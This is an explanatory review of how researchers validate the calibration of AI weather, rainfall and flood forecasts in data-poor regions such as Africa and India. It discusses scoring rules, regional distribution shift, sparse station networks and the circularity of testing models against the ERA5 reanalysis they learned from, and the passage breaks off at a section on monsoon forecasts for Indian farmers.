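# Validating AI models in regions that lack the data used to calibrate them

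## What calibration means and why it can fail in a new region

Many AI models output probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 4% chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Developers check these probabilities against records of what happened, which they can do only where such records exist. The model may then be used in a country that keeps few records, where nobody can check directly whether events given a 70% chance still happen seven times in ten. Meteorologists have had this problem for decades, because a few centres run forecast models for the whole globe but weather stations are spread very unevenly.

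A recent case is WeatherNext 3, an AI weather model that Google runs. Every hour it produces a new global forecast reaching 15 days ahead. Each forecast is an ensemble of 64 slightly different versions, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared the rainfall forecasts with three records of past rain. Ground radar data is high quality but covers only the contiguous United States. Rain gauges are also reliable, but some parts of the world have hardly any. IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rain mainly from satellites, covers the globe. However, WeatherNext 3 was also trained on IMERG, so it is not an independent check, as Rasp and colleagues acknowledge.

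The size of the improvement depends on which of the three records is used to measure it. At short range, the new model's error score was lower than that of earlier global models by up to 60% against IMERG, 30% against the radars and 10% against the gauges. (The gauge figure is for daily totals and the other two are for six-hour totals, so the comparison is rough.) Rasp and colleagues used IMERG to check whether the stated probabilities of rain match how often it rains. A forecaster in Chad who wants to know how often it rains there when the model gives a 70% chance therefore has to rely on a satellite product that the model itself learned to predict.

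The problem was clearer for temperature. The developers trained this part of the model on about 5,000 airport stations and about 15,000 others, mainly in Europe and North America. They noticed strong biases in places with few observations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce them, they added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, using values from gridded weather analyses instead of measurements. The biases shrank greatly, and scores at the stations held back for testing did not get worse. But those test stations were a random 5% of the network, so they were concentrated in the same regions as the rest, and a test on them alone could easily have missed the biases in the Andes.

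### What the scores measure

A forecast is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists call this reliability. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help a farmer decide when to cut hay. It lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A forecast can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as when it gives a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and 80% before every dry one.

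Meteorologists also use the word "resolution" for discrimination. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes the two terms by whether one starts from the forecast or from the outcome, but they can be treated as the same here.

The forecast of 30% every day is called climatology, a forecast that states only the past frequencies for that place and time of year. It requires a record of past observations but no weather model. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation* (Walz, Knippertz and colleagues, 2024) uses a climatology that pools all past days from the same calendar month. For a day in January 2014, the chance of rain was the share of the 403 January days from 2001 to 2013 that had more than 0.2 mm.

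To compare forecasts, meteorologists reduce these properties to a single number. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

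For a quantity such as rainfall there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The forecast is now a whole distribution, in which F(z) is the stated probability of at most z millimetres, and y is the amount that fell:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The term 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 for thresholds at or above the observed amount and 0 for thresholds below it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold and is measured in millimetres. A forecast that gives equal chances to 0 mm and 10 mm scores 2.5 mm whichever happens. A forecast of 10 mm with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 10 mm if the day stays dry. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is proper and lower is better. The 60%, 30% and 10% above are based on the CRPS.

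A raw score means little alone, since some weather is simply easier to forecast: anyone can predict a dry week in the Sahara. The skill score deals with this by measuring the share by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the reference)

Zero means no improvement over the reference, and a negative value means the reference did better. The reference here is climatology, but using a different one can change the value.

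### Splitting a score into its parts

Two forecasts can have the same score for quite different reasons. Walz and colleagues therefore split the mean score of each forecast into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the penalty for probabilities that do not match observed frequencies, and discrimination is the credit for telling wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. For the Brier score, it equals f(1 − f), where f is how often the event happens. A climatological forecast, which always gives the event's past frequency as its probability, gets this same score if that frequency still holds.

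Suppose a rain forecast has a miscalibration of 0.06 and a discrimination of 0.02, in a place where the uncertainty is 0.20 (rain on about 28% of days). Its Brier score is 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.24. Climatology scores 0.20, so the forecast's skill is 1 − 0.24/0.20 = −0.2, and users would do better to rely on the past frequency of rain. Recalibration means using recorded outcomes to adjust the model's probabilities until they match the observed frequencies. If this removed the miscalibration entirely, the score would fall to 0.18 and the skill would rise to 1 − 0.18/0.20 = +0.1. The forecast would then be mildly useful, although the model would contain no more information about the weather than before.

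The formula implies that a forecast is no better than climatology when its miscalibration equals its discrimination. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) also uses this point to mark where a forecast becomes useless. Forecasts for tropical Africa have had little margin above it. Walz and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work on physics-based models and found that the models struggled to beat climatology for tropical rain. In West and Central Equatorial Africa, the gain stayed limited even after statistical correction. When discrimination is this low, a small amount of miscalibration is enough to make a forecast worse than climatology.

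### How regions differ

Calibration depends on both the model and the place where it is used. Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, uses the term geographic distribution shift for when a model is used on a different mix of locations from the one in its training data. In one of Crasto's tests, models had to classify satellite images from more than 200 countries by land use. A model with standard training classified 67.1% of the test images correctly on average, and 47.6% on the worst continent. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show that an average can hide much worse performance in one region.

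A new region can differ from the old one in its inputs, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. These shifts have different consequences and usually occur together.

When the inputs shift, the model receives data unlike most or all of what it was trained on. WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts for the Himalayas are an example. The physics linking altitude to temperature is the same in Nepal as in Colorado, but a model trained with hardly any high-altitude stations has to extrapolate both its forecasts and its stated uncertainty.

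A model can lose its calibration in a new region if the outcome is more or less common there, even when every input looks familiar. Suppose a model is well calibrated in a region where it rains on half of all days, and one morning it outputs 70%. Before the morning's evidence (humidity, pressure, cloud), the odds of rain were 0.5/0.5, or 1 to 1. A probability of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33. In a region where it rains on a fifth of days, the starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The same evidence raises them to 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, so the probability of rain is 0.58/1.58, or about 37%, but without a correction the model still outputs 70%.

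The calculation assumes that evidence of this kind precedes the same share of wet days in both regions, and the same share of dry days, so that only the frequency of rain differs. If this holds, the local frequency of rain is the only new number the correction needs.

To work out the scores in this example, suppose the model has only two outputs, 70% and 30%, and gives each on half of the days in its home region.

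| | Home region | Drier region |
|---|---|---|
| Days with rain | 50% | 20% |
| Rain after an output of 70% | 70% | 37% |
| Rain after an output of 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.067 |
| Discrimination | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Skill against climatology | +0.16 | −0.31 |

The Brier score is the same in both regions, but the model has gone from being more accurate than climatology to being much less accurate, a change that comparing raw scores would miss. Climatology is a better forecast in the new region: where it rains on only a fifth of days, a constant forecast of 20% is already fairly good. Replacing the model's two outputs with 37% and 10% lowers the Brier score to 0.143 and raises the skill to +0.11. The skill remains below the original +0.16 because the same evidence separates wet days from dry ones less usefully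 where wet days are scarce.

The remaining kind of shift, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is the hardest to repair. Walz and colleagues found examples of it within northern tropical Africa. They scored how well each of 20 weather variables ranks days by the rain that follows. A score of 0.5 means no relation, a higher score means that more of the variable goes with more rain, and a lower score means that it goes with less. For relative humidity some five or six kilometres up, during the July to September monsoon, the scores ran from about 0.35 to 0.75 depending on the location. Moister air at that height goes with more rain in the dry north but tends to go with less in the main rain belt. Walz and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that where moisture is plentiful, the heaviest rain comes from large organised storms, which dry air aloft helps to sustain. Rain evaporates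 into the dry air, and the chilled air sinks and sets off new storms. The relation between rain and temperature about a kilometre and a half up also reverses at around 12 degrees north, with heavy rain going with cooler air on one side and warmer air on the other.

A model trained on humidity in one of these zones would get the direction of the relationship wrong in the other, and correcting for how often it rains would not fix the error. A model that also receives the location, or the total moisture in the air column, could learn both patterns, but only if its training data cover both zones.

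Each kind of shift also takes different data to detect. Unfamiliar inputs can be detected from the inputs alone, which satellites and analyses supply almost everywhere. A different frequency of rain can be detected from a count of wet days. Detecting a changed relation between inputs and outcomes requires records of both the model's inputs and what then happened, from the same days in that region.

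### Few stations to build with and few to check with

Such records are scarcest where forecasters would most need them. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a United Nations fund, pays for weather stations in poorer countries. Its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) states that only 9% of the surface stations that international rules require in the least developed countries and small island states report to the agreed standard. For stations that measure the upper air, usually by balloon, the share is 13%. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report.

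Those figures cover poor countries on every continent. In Africa, the density of stations that meet WMO standards is an eighth of the recommended level, according to the Earth-science magazine Eos (2025). Germany has more reporting surface stations than all of Africa, which has less than a third of the stations it once had. War and poverty explain much of the loss. In Rwanda, the average number of reporting stations fell from more than 50 to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide, and took nearly 15 years to recover. As of October 2024, Chad was sending 3% of its required surface observations. The stations that do report are often in cities or along roads, so they don't represent the whole country well.

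Official registers can overstate coverage because a listed station may not send any data. WMO's *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations* counts 1,045 African surface stations that governments had designated for the global network by June 2023, up from 589 at the start of that year. Weather radars are even rarer. Most African countries have no working radar, according to *Oya* (2025), a Google paper on estimating rain from satellites. There are exceptions, and coverage is improving. Tanzania had seven radars by 2024, Eos reports, and the non-governmental Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory has installed more than 750 low-cost stations in 23 countries.

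A shortage of weather instruments makes it harder both to produce a forecast and to check it. Readings from a rain gauge or thermometer feed the analysis from which a forecast starts and the archive from which an AI model learns. They also supply the ground truth, the record of what happened that is used to score the forecast. Where the instrument is missing, all three lack its data. Most AI weather models learn from reanalyses, which are gridded reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. The main one, ERA5, has known errors in African rainfall, which Nath and colleagues trace to inadequate observations.

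Global MetNet, a Google model that forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead, shows how a lack of ground radar affects both training and testing. In *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*, Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues (2025) trained one version with ground radar among its inputs and one without. The radar helped only in regions that have it, such as the United States, and they saw no influence elsewhere. They checked the forecasts against ground radar in the United States, Europe and Japan. Where there were no ground observations, they used a dataset from a satellite that carries its own radar. That satellite returns to a given place only about every two and a half days, and its data had also been the model's main training target, so the test in those regions relied on the same source as the training.

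A worldwide average does not solve this problem. The Joint Working Group warns that pooling results from many places biases them towards regions with more stations. If 95 of every 100 stations are in well-observed regions and the error at the other five doubles, the pooled error rises by only 5%. New stations cannot quickly fill the gap either, because a gauge installed this year has no record of the last thirty. A few seasons of records may be enough to roughly assess calibration for ordinary days, but they will not be enough for rare floods.

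Nath and colleagues conclude that global evaluation alone cannot show whether AI rainfall forecasts are useful in Africa. Experts disagree about what should replace or supplement it. One view is that a model that has passed tests across many climates deserves considerable trust in a place with a similar climate, even if that place has no records of its own. Others would require local observations before anyone relies on the model's probabilities, because a model can perform well on average worldwide and still fail in one country. Statisticians have also proposed estimating a model's local performance without local outcomes, using the inputs it receives there and what its developers know about its errors elsewhere. Some forecasters would recalibrate the model with whatever local outcomes exist before judging it, because a model with poor raw scores can still distinguish more likely events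 from less likely ones, and recalibration would make that ability usable.

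## The case for trusting a model tested worldwide

Northern Australia and much of West Africa have a similar hot savanna climate with a single rainy season. Australia has far more weather radars and rain gauges, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from Australian records how storms behave in such a climate. People who trust global testing expect most of what the model learns there to apply in a country like Burkina Faso, because the atmosphere obeys the same physics in both places. On this view, a lack of local records matters little if the model has done well in enough places with a similar climate. Training on many regions also helps when a relationship differs in direction from one region to another, as the one between humidity and rain does within northern tropical Africa.

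Supporters also argue that waiting for local proof leaves people at risk. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) collects the figures for floods. About 1.8 billion people are vulnerable to them, almost 90% in low- and middle-income countries. Early warning can cut deaths by up to 43% and economic losses by 35% to 50%. The World Bank has estimated that raising warning systems in developing countries to the standard of developed ones would save an average of 23,000 lives a year. Local proof takes years to gather. A river reaches its five-year flood level about twice a decade, so a gauge installed today would probably record only a couple of such floods by 2036. The 23,000 figure covers whole warning systems, including getting warnings to people, so a better model alone would save only some of those lives.

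The forecasts now in use often lack local validation too. The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European service that covers the whole world, has 1,995 calibrated stations. For rivers without a gauge, its developers borrow settings from gauged catchments that are nearby or have a similar climate, according to *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026). GloFAS therefore already relies on the resemblance between regions. A government that kept using GloFAS but demanded local validation from an AI model would be holding the AI model to a stricter standard.

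This argument assumes that the new forecast is better in places without records. Global benchmarks offer some evidence of this, but tests that withhold data for some places from the model give more direct evidence.

### How a global benchmark works

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark for AI weather models. Developers leave 2020 out of their training data, and the benchmark scores forecasts started twice a day throughout that year, mostly against the reanalysis ERA5. It first converts every forecast to the same coarse grid, with cells 1.5 degrees wide (about 170 km at the equator), so that less detailed models are not at a disadvantage.

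Cells on such a grid get narrower towards the poles, so a simple average would give the Arctic too much influence. The benchmark therefore weights each band of latitude by its area:

w = (sin b − sin a) ÷ m

Here a and b are the band's lower and upper latitudes, and m is the mean of sin b − sin a over all bands. A cell at 60 degrees north counts about half as much as one at the equator. The tropics make up 40% of the weighted average, compared with 26% if every cell counted equally.

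Weighting errors by area is fairer to Africa than averaging over weather stations, because Germany has more reporting stations than Africa but covers less than 0.1% of the Earth's surface, compared with Africa's 6%. But a global average can still hide a bad result in one country. Chad covers about 0.25% of the Earth's surface, so if the error there doubled from an average level, the global error would rise by only about 0.25%. The separate regional scores on the WeatherBench 2 website are therefore more useful to a forecaster in Chad than the global scores.

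A held-out year tests a model on new weather but not new places. Most of the AI models in the benchmark had trained on ERA5 data for the whole globe, including Chad. If ERA5 showed too many days of light rain over the Congo every year, a model that reproduced this error would get a good score. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues consider ERA5 accurate for large-scale pressure patterns and for winds and temperatures high above the ground. They trust it much less for rain, and call their own rainfall scores a placeholder until better data is available.

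The benchmark also includes a rough check of calibration. It divides the spread of an ensemble by the typical error of its average. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the forecast is overconfident. In 2020 the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was close to 1 worldwide for most variables, but overconfident for rain. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues warn against reading too much into global ratios, because the tropics and the higher latitudes differ, and an ensemble that is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other can look well calibrated overall.

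In a more recent study, *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026) compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with three physical models: ECMWF's IFS, the German ICON and the American GEFS. They scored forecasts from September 2024 to November 2025, one to ten days ahead, mainly against JRA-3Q, a Japanese reanalysis. They repeated the evaluation with ERA5, weather stations and, for rain, the satellite product IMERG. AIFS was trained on ERA5, so using ERA5 alone might have given it an advantage.

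AIFS was the most skilful model for temperature, rain and wind at every lead time, though it did not provide the fourth variable, humidity. Three days ahead, it explained 53% more of the day-to-day variance in rainfall worldwide than ICON, the next best model. In the tropics it explained 232% more than GEFS. GEFS was the weakest model overall, and tropical rain is hard for all the models to predict, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. An increase from 6% of the variance to 20% would produce it.

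Puthiyaveettil and colleagues found that the models ranked much the same by correlation whichever reference they used, although results for rain depended on the reference more than those for temperature did. This is good evidence for choosing AIFS over the other three, even in a country with few stations. It is weaker evidence that AIFS predicts the right amounts of rain, because the rainfall in its forecasts varied less from day to day as the lead time grew. A forecast can correlate well with observations by rising and falling at the right times but still understate the heaviest rain.

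### Flood models tested on hidden rivers

River floods allow a more direct test. A river gauge measures the water that drains from everywhere upstream, and thousands of gauges have long records. Researchers can withhold some gauges from training, forecast floods on those rivers as if they had never been measured, and compare the forecasts with the withheld records.

Nearing and colleagues did this in 2024 with 5,680 gauges. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. For each river, the model received a year of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and fixed facts about the catchment, such as its area and elevation, but no measurements of the river itself. The researchers split the gauges at random into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this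 until they had tested every group. They also kept the years used for testing out of the training data.

A forecast counted as correct if the predicted and measured flows both passed a flood threshold within two days of each other. Each model's F1 score combined the share of its predicted floods that happened with the share of actual floods that it predicted, with 1 being a perfect score. For floods of a size expected every two years, the AI model scored higher than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For floods up to the five-year level, its forecasts five days ahead were at least about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had calibrated it at some of the test gauges.

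The AI model's scores were low. Its average F1 for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a score of 0.21 means the model misses about four in five floods and about four in five of its warnings are wrong. In Africa, the model was not measurably better than GloFAS at predicting floods of a size expected every year, although it was better at predicting rarer ones.

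Nearing and colleagues took the threshold for the forecasts from the model's own simulated history, and the threshold for the measurements from the gauge record. A model that put every flow at half its true value could therefore still get a perfect score. Setting thresholds this way is useful for a river without a gauge, because a forecaster can still work out the model's threshold and warn that the water will be unusually high for that river. But the forecaster cannot conclude from a good score that the model has the volume of water right.

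A random split is also fairly easy on the model, since many hidden gauges have neighbours or similar rivers in the training data. Nearing and colleagues therefore ran harder tests that hid whole river systems, continents or climate zones. The preprint of their study, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), reports that GloFAS performed about as well as the AI model on some measures when entire climate zones were hidden. This was a severe test for the AI model because GloFAS did not face the same restriction, but the result still suggests that much of the model's advantage comes from training on similar climates. That supports the reasoning about Australia and Burkina Faso, but it also means the reasoning is weak for a region whose climate has few well-measured counterparts.

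Other work also suggests that an LSTM needs broad training data. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) reports that, on 17 basins treated as ungauged, even an LSTM trained on 70 basins did worse than a method that combines several river models and weights them by catchment characteristics. The LSTM sometimes did worse with 20 or 30 training basins than with three. A small country that trained its own LSTM on a few dozen rivers might well get worse forecasts than it would from the global model.

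In a more recent test in Europe, Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, 2026) built a model that passes information downstream along a map of the river network. Adding the map substantially improved forecasts of river flow and floods, particularly at locations treated as ungauged. This is encouraging for filling gaps within a well-measured continent, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would work in the Sahel.

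Worldwide tests of this kind are becoming harder to run because recent river records are scarce. ECMWF's new flood model, AIFL, was trained on 18,588 gauges, but only 2,003 of them had continuous records for the test period of 2021 to 2024. Taccari and colleagues decided that holding out some of these rivers would leave too few for a representative test, so they tested the model on later years at rivers it had already trained on. They used a modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score that combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. The median score was 0.66, and Africa had the lowest median of any continent. These results show how well the model performs in new weather but aren't evidence that it transfers to new rivers.

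### Rain forecasts without radar

Google's short-range rain model, Global MetNet, is a riskier case of transfer because Google already shows its forecasts to millions of people in Search. Agrawal and colleagues scored it mainly with the critical success index, which is correct rain forecasts divided by the sum of correct rain forecasts, misses and false alarms. In the United States, with ground radar as the reference, the version that takes no radar input beat the country's own high-resolution physical model at every lead time. Measured against satellite radar, it scored at least as well in the tropics as ECMWF's main physical model did in the middle latitudes, for most lead times and rain rates.

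Part of the gain comes from speed. The ECMWF forecast takes about six hours to become available, so a forecaster who wants to know about the next hour has to use the seventh hour of an older run. On 24 April 2024, the ECMWF forecast almost entirely missed a large storm system in West Africa, but Global MetNet captured it. A single storm is weak evidence, but it illustrates what people would lose if Google held the model back until Africa had radars.

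For the American result, Agrawal and colleagues removed radar from the model's inputs but still trained it to predict radar measurements from the United States, Europe and Japan as a secondary task. The result therefore only approximates a test in a region without radar. A stricter test would remove Japanese radar from training entirely and then use it to score the forecasts for Japan.

Global MetNet also predicts heavy rain too often. Agrawal and colleagues turned its probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts using cut-offs chosen to maximise the critical success index. They argue that too many warnings of extreme rain are better than too few, and that other cut-offs could correct the frequency with little downside. But choosing those cut-offs requires a record of how often heavy rain falls, and in most of Africa that record would again have to come from satellites.

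### Hidden rivers and unmeasured ones

The rivers that researchers withhold from a model to test it may differ from rivers that nobody has measured. According to *Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network*, gauges are disproportionately on large rivers that flow all year and drain populated land. Few gauges are on rivers that sometimes run dry, where flood models tend to do worst, so these tests probably overstate how well a model will do in dry regions. The bias towards large rivers may have the opposite effect, since Nearing and colleagues' model generally did better in small basins.

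Hiding a river gauge in Germany also leaves the model with rainfall estimates that draw on German weather stations, whereas an unmeasured river in Chad has few stations nearby. Both the 2024 flood model and the European one used rainfall data based on rain gauges. Input quality also varies between continents. Taccari and colleagues found that the rainfall in ECMWF's forecasts differed from the reanalysis most in Africa and South America. A more realistic test would also reduce the weather data to what is available in Chad.

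Google's flood researchers have addressed part of this objection by estimating how much the lack of gauges reduces a global model's skill (Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg, 2026, *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution*). They found that a basin's dryness matters more than whether it has a gauge. Putting gauges in every basin would raise the model's skill score, which compares its forecasts with the river's mean flow, by about 20%, or 0.1 on average. On these figures, a missing gauge makes a forecast worse but does not usually make it useless. However, the loss is largest in Africa, and the estimate relies on experiments with rivers that have gauges, so it may be too optimistic about rivers that never had one.

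Most of these tests also provide little evidence about whether the models' probabilities are accurate. The 2024 flood model produces a full probability distribution for each day's flow, but Nearing and colleagues scored only its median. AIFL predicts a single value, and the main tests of Global MetNet used yes-or-no forecasts. A model could correctly identify the rivers in most danger and still give a 60% chance to floods that happen 30% of the time. The harm caused by delay therefore justifies some uses better than others. Where people have no flood forecast, an alert that a river will be unusually high is probably worth sending even if the stated probability is wrong, as long as they can tolerate the false alarms. But an aid agency that pays out cash whenever the stated chance of a flood passes 60% needs that probability to be accurate. With this model, most of its payments could go to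 places that didn't flood.

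## The case for requiring local observations first

An AI model that learns from a flawed record will probably repeat the flaws, and a test against the same record cannot reveal them. This is the main argument for requiring local observations before anyone relies on a weather model's probabilities. Researchers usually score AI weather models against ERA5, the same reanalysis that most of the models learned from. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced Google DeepMind's model of that name, compared it with Huawei's Pangu-Weather in this way and found that GraphCast scored better on 99.2% of 252 measures. The practice is still common. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (November 2026) starts every forecast from ERA5 and scores it against ERA5.

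Suppose the gauges in a district average 20 mm of rain on a day when ERA5 has 8 mm, and a model that learned from ERA5 forecasts 9 mm. Its error is 1 mm against ERA5 and 11 mm against the gauges. The full error has two parts:

forecast − observation = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − observation)

A test against ERA5 measures only the first part. It can also rank models in the wrong order. A better model that forecast 18 mm would differ from ERA5 by 10 mm and would score worse than the model that forecast 9 mm.

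ERA5's own errors are likely to be largest where observations are scarce, because it relies more on its physical model there. Satellites help correct that model's errors over both Germany and Chad, but Germany also has dense surface readings that correct many of them, while Chad has few such readings. Rainfall is a particular problem. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), which describes a benchmark for severe weather, reports that ERA5 does not directly use rain measurements such as radar data and often differs widely from gauges. The benchmark uses observations where it can, but uses ERA5 in regions without public observations, where ERA5 is often hardest to trust. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) notes that ERA5 is too dry even in the United States and warns that AI models may inherit its errors.

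Scoring a model against the analysis it was trained on avoids penalising it for systematic differences between that analysis and others of the same weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) acknowledges that ERA5 may favour AI models, and repeats its comparison using analyses from ECMWF's operational system, with broadly consistent results. But ERA5 comes from an earlier version of the same system, so the two could easily share errors.

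The analyses used to score models can disagree enough to change the result. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) evaluates AI models trained on ECMWF's operational analyses. They clearly beat ECMWF's physical model over mountains when scored against those analyses, but lost most of that advantage when scored against ERA5.

Restricting a test to one country does not make it independent. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) splits the country into four regions and examines pressure patterns, temperature and humidity above the ground. In three of the four months studied, GraphCast beat ECMWF's physical model in every region. However, both models were scored against the same analysis they had started from. GraphCast's good scores in the north therefore show that it follows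 that analysis over the Amazon, but not whether the analysis is accurate there.

### Seven AI models over India

To avoid this circularity, *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared seven AI models with measurements from India. The models were FourCastNet, its successor FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. The study scored their 2022 forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground against 458 stations of the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, and against ERA5 for the same region. Errors against the stations were generally 15% to 45% larger than errors against ERA5, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead.

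Most of the models had their smallest errors against ERA5, and none had them against the station observations. The exceptions fit the circularity argument. Aurora had its smallest errors against ECMWF's operational forecasts, which were in the mixture of datasets Microsoft had trained it on. GraphCast, which Google had fine-tuned on those forecasts, also matched them most closely beyond one day ahead.

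Three of the models, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, also forecast rain, which Gupta and colleagues compared with IMD's rain gauges from late May to early October. Over the whole country and season, the day-ahead forecasts agreed well with the gauges, though they were slightly too wet. The daily amounts were less accurate, with too much light to moderate rain and too few days above 50 mm in all three models. In Kerala, they missed a burst of extreme rain in late July. The models' mix of light and heavy days closely matched ERA5's, so testing against ERA5 would probably not have revealed the problem.

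Gupta and colleagues point out that gauges also have errors. Wind and splashing can make a gauge record less rain than fell, and a sparse network can miss storms. They think this under-recording is the most likely reason the models looked too wet. But it is a poor explanation for the heavy days missing from the forecasts, because if the gauges recorded too little on those days, the true amounts were even further above the forecasts.

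The best model for rain depended on the year. GraphCast had lower errors than AIFS at most lead times in 2022, but in 2024 AIFS did better beyond the first day. A weather service with one season of local data could therefore have picked the wrong model.

### Stations in Africa and worldwide

Two studies found that AI weather models were less accurate in Africa than in Europe. Ligawa, Kaburia and wa Maina (2025) compared GraphCast's forecasts with measurements from more than 100 stations across Africa. Russo (2026) reports that the errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice those typical of Europe. Wa Maina attributes the errors to GraphCast having learned mainly from ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather, and says the model needs further training on regional data. *Towards Affordable Weather Forecasting in South Africa* found that Aurora also did worse over South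 Africa than over Europe and the United States.

We would expect the doubling if ERA5 is poorer in Africa, but that doesn't prove ERA5 is the cause. Tropical storms are harder to forecast than European fronts, so raw errors could differ between the continents even if the training data were equally good.

A larger test gives a better idea of where such errors come from. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*, scored seven AI models' forecasts of surface weather in 2025, a year that none of them had trained on. They used ERA5, ECMWF's operational analyses and 11,539 weather stations as references. One day ahead, the models' typical temperature errors were 0.7 to 1.1°C against ERA5 and 2.3 to 2.7°C against the stations. The results for AIFS show how the gap changed with lead time:

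| Root-mean-square error of AIFS | 1 day ahead | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, against ERA5 (°C) | 0.72 | 1.43 | 2.60 |
| Temperature, against stations (°C) | 2.28 | 2.72 | 4.16 |
| West–east wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | 0.84 | 2.40 | 4.26 |
| West–east wind, against stations (m/s) | 1.96 | 2.32 | 3.17 |

(For the station rows, Li and colleagues started the forecasts from operational analyses instead of ERA5, but this has only a small effect on the comparison.)

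ERA5's temperatures differed from the stations by 2.14°C on average, measured in the same way. If AIFS's differences from ERA5 are unrelated to ERA5's differences from the stations, their squares add, and the expected error of AIFS against the stations is √(0.72² + 2.14²) = 2.26°C, close to the 2.28°C observed. This rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the extra error one day ahead comes from the difference between ERA5 and the stations.

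*Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* (Wahl, 2026) recommends comparing a model's errors against observations with those of the reanalysis it was trained on. Wahl, who works at the German weather service, expects the two to be roughly equal. If the model's error is larger, it may have failed to reproduce the reanalysis. A smaller error raises the question of where the extra information came from.

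It is easy to read too much into the gap between the station and ERA5 scores, because they differ partly in the places they cover. At longer lead times, AIFS's wind errors were smaller against the stations than against ERA5, probably because the ERA5 score covers the whole globe, most of which is ocean with strong winds, while the station score comes mainly from land. The comparison in MAUSAM has less of this problem, since both of its scores are for India.

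Li and colleagues also replaced some station readings in their ground truth with ERA5 values. They did this wherever the station's temperature in degrees Celsius was more than six times ERA5's. This rule removes absurd readings, but near freezing it also removes plausible ones, such as 7°C where ERA5 has 1°C. It should matter little in the tropics.

Measuring errors against weather stations instead of ERA5 changed the size of the errors much more than the ranking of the models. In ten-day forecasts, two Chinese models, FengWu and FuXi, had the lowest temperature errors against both. A weather service might reasonably use a global benchmark to choose a model for temperature, but it would need local observations to find out how large the errors will be.

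### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Researchers working with India's agriculture ministry checked whether the probabilities in AI forecasts matched how often events happened, which neither MAUSAM nor RealBench did. The check was for a programme that sent forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025. Each week, the farmers received the chances that the monsoon rains would start locally in the coming weeks. The start date matters because a farmer who plants after a few early showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows.

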